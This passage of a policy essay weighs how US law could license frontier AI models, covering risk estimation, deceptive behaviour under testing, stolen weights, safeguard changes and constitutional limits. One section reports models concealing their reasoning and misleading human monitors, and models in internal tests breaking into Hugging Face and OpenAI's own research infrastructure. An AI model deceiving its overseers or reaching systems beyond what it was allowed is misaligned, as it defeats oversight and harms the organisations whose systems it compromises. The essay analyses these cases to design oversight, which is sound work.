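This method has an advantage over testing one ability at a time. If an attack needs four steps to succeed and a model doubles the chance of each, the attack becomes 16 times as likely, although no single test shows more than a doubling. Errors multiply in the same way, so if analysts overestimate each of the four chances by a factor of two, the final figure will be 16 times too high. A regulator could therefore use the method to find which safeguards matter most, but it would be risky to use the result to decide whether a model needs full approval or can take a light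 route.

Defenders of a light route can reply that full approval also requires officials to know what a model can do. But a wrong guess does less harm under full approval. If officials review every model above a low compute threshold, a surprising result delays the model, whereas if the developer has already classified it as low-risk, the surprise may come after release. The best compromise is a low, simple threshold for entering review, after which officials can quickly clear the models that turn out to be harmless.

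### Deceptive tests, stolen weights and changed safeguards

A model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report that some advanced internal models at leading companies have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. This makes any approval based on reading a model's answers less reliable, including approval by a government agency. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

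The best response is to examine more than the model's answers. Evaluators inside the company can look at training records, internal incidents and the model's behavior in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs that it is being tested. Mowshowitz writes that companies promised evaluators full access but have so far given them less, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could specify what evaluators may see and punish them for leaks. It would also need to cover models before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, describes how the models that broke into Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure during internal tests.

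Released weights are the strongest reason for full approval, because no later order can bring them back. A light route is easier to defend for hosted models, which run on the developer's own servers and can be withdrawn. But this depends on the developer's security, because a hosted model can't be fully recalled if a foreign state steals its weights. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, assessments put the leading laboratories at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

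The main reply is that open models let outside researchers inspect them and give smaller companies an alternative to the large developers. An American licence also can't stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model. These are good reasons to leave ordinary open models alone, but much weaker ones for the first open model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, because a mistaken release would be permanent and nobody else would have released such a model yet.

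Safeguards are a subtler problem, because a developer can change them without touching the model. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests when the system is approved, and the developer later relaxes it to 97 percent because it blocks too many harmless ones. Three times as many dangerous requests now get through, even though the update looks minor.

Requiring approval for every change would also be dangerous, since developers need to fix newly discovered weaknesses within hours. A sensible rule would let developers tighten safeguards immediately but require a new check before loosening them. Some changes do both, for example by blocking more cyberattacks but fewer questions about biology. The FDA's change control plans suggest a solution in which the developer and the regulator agree in advance on a set of tests, and any new version must do at least as well on each. The developer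 shouldn't see all the test questions, or it could tune its safeguards to them.

### Legal limits on a federal licence

No federal statute gives an agency general power to license AI models, and existing law is a weak basis for claiming that power. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Congress would therefore need to explicitly authorize an agency to license models or block them.

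The First Amendment may be a harder obstacle. Courts presume that it is unconstitutional to require government permission before someone speaks. In a 2000 case about export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects computer source code. Model weights are different, since nobody can read them as an argument or an explanation. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A licence for hosted services would probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing weights, even though approval matters most for weights.

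Congress could reduce this risk through procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act quickly, go to court themselves and prove their case there. ARI's emergency orders would follow a similar pattern. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could last 45 days before an ordinary court challenge.

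Private checkers raise a separate constitutional question, because Congress can't hand government power to a private body without federal supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA, the private body that oversees brokers, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A private AI body with a legal power to refuse releases would probably need a federal agency above it. A voluntary body avoids that problem, but an agreement among competitors to hold back products can violate antitrust law.

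Politics may matter more than any of these cases. Democrats will take over Congress in January with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will need 60 votes to end debate on most Senate bills, and two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto from Trump, who prefers the industry to police itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.
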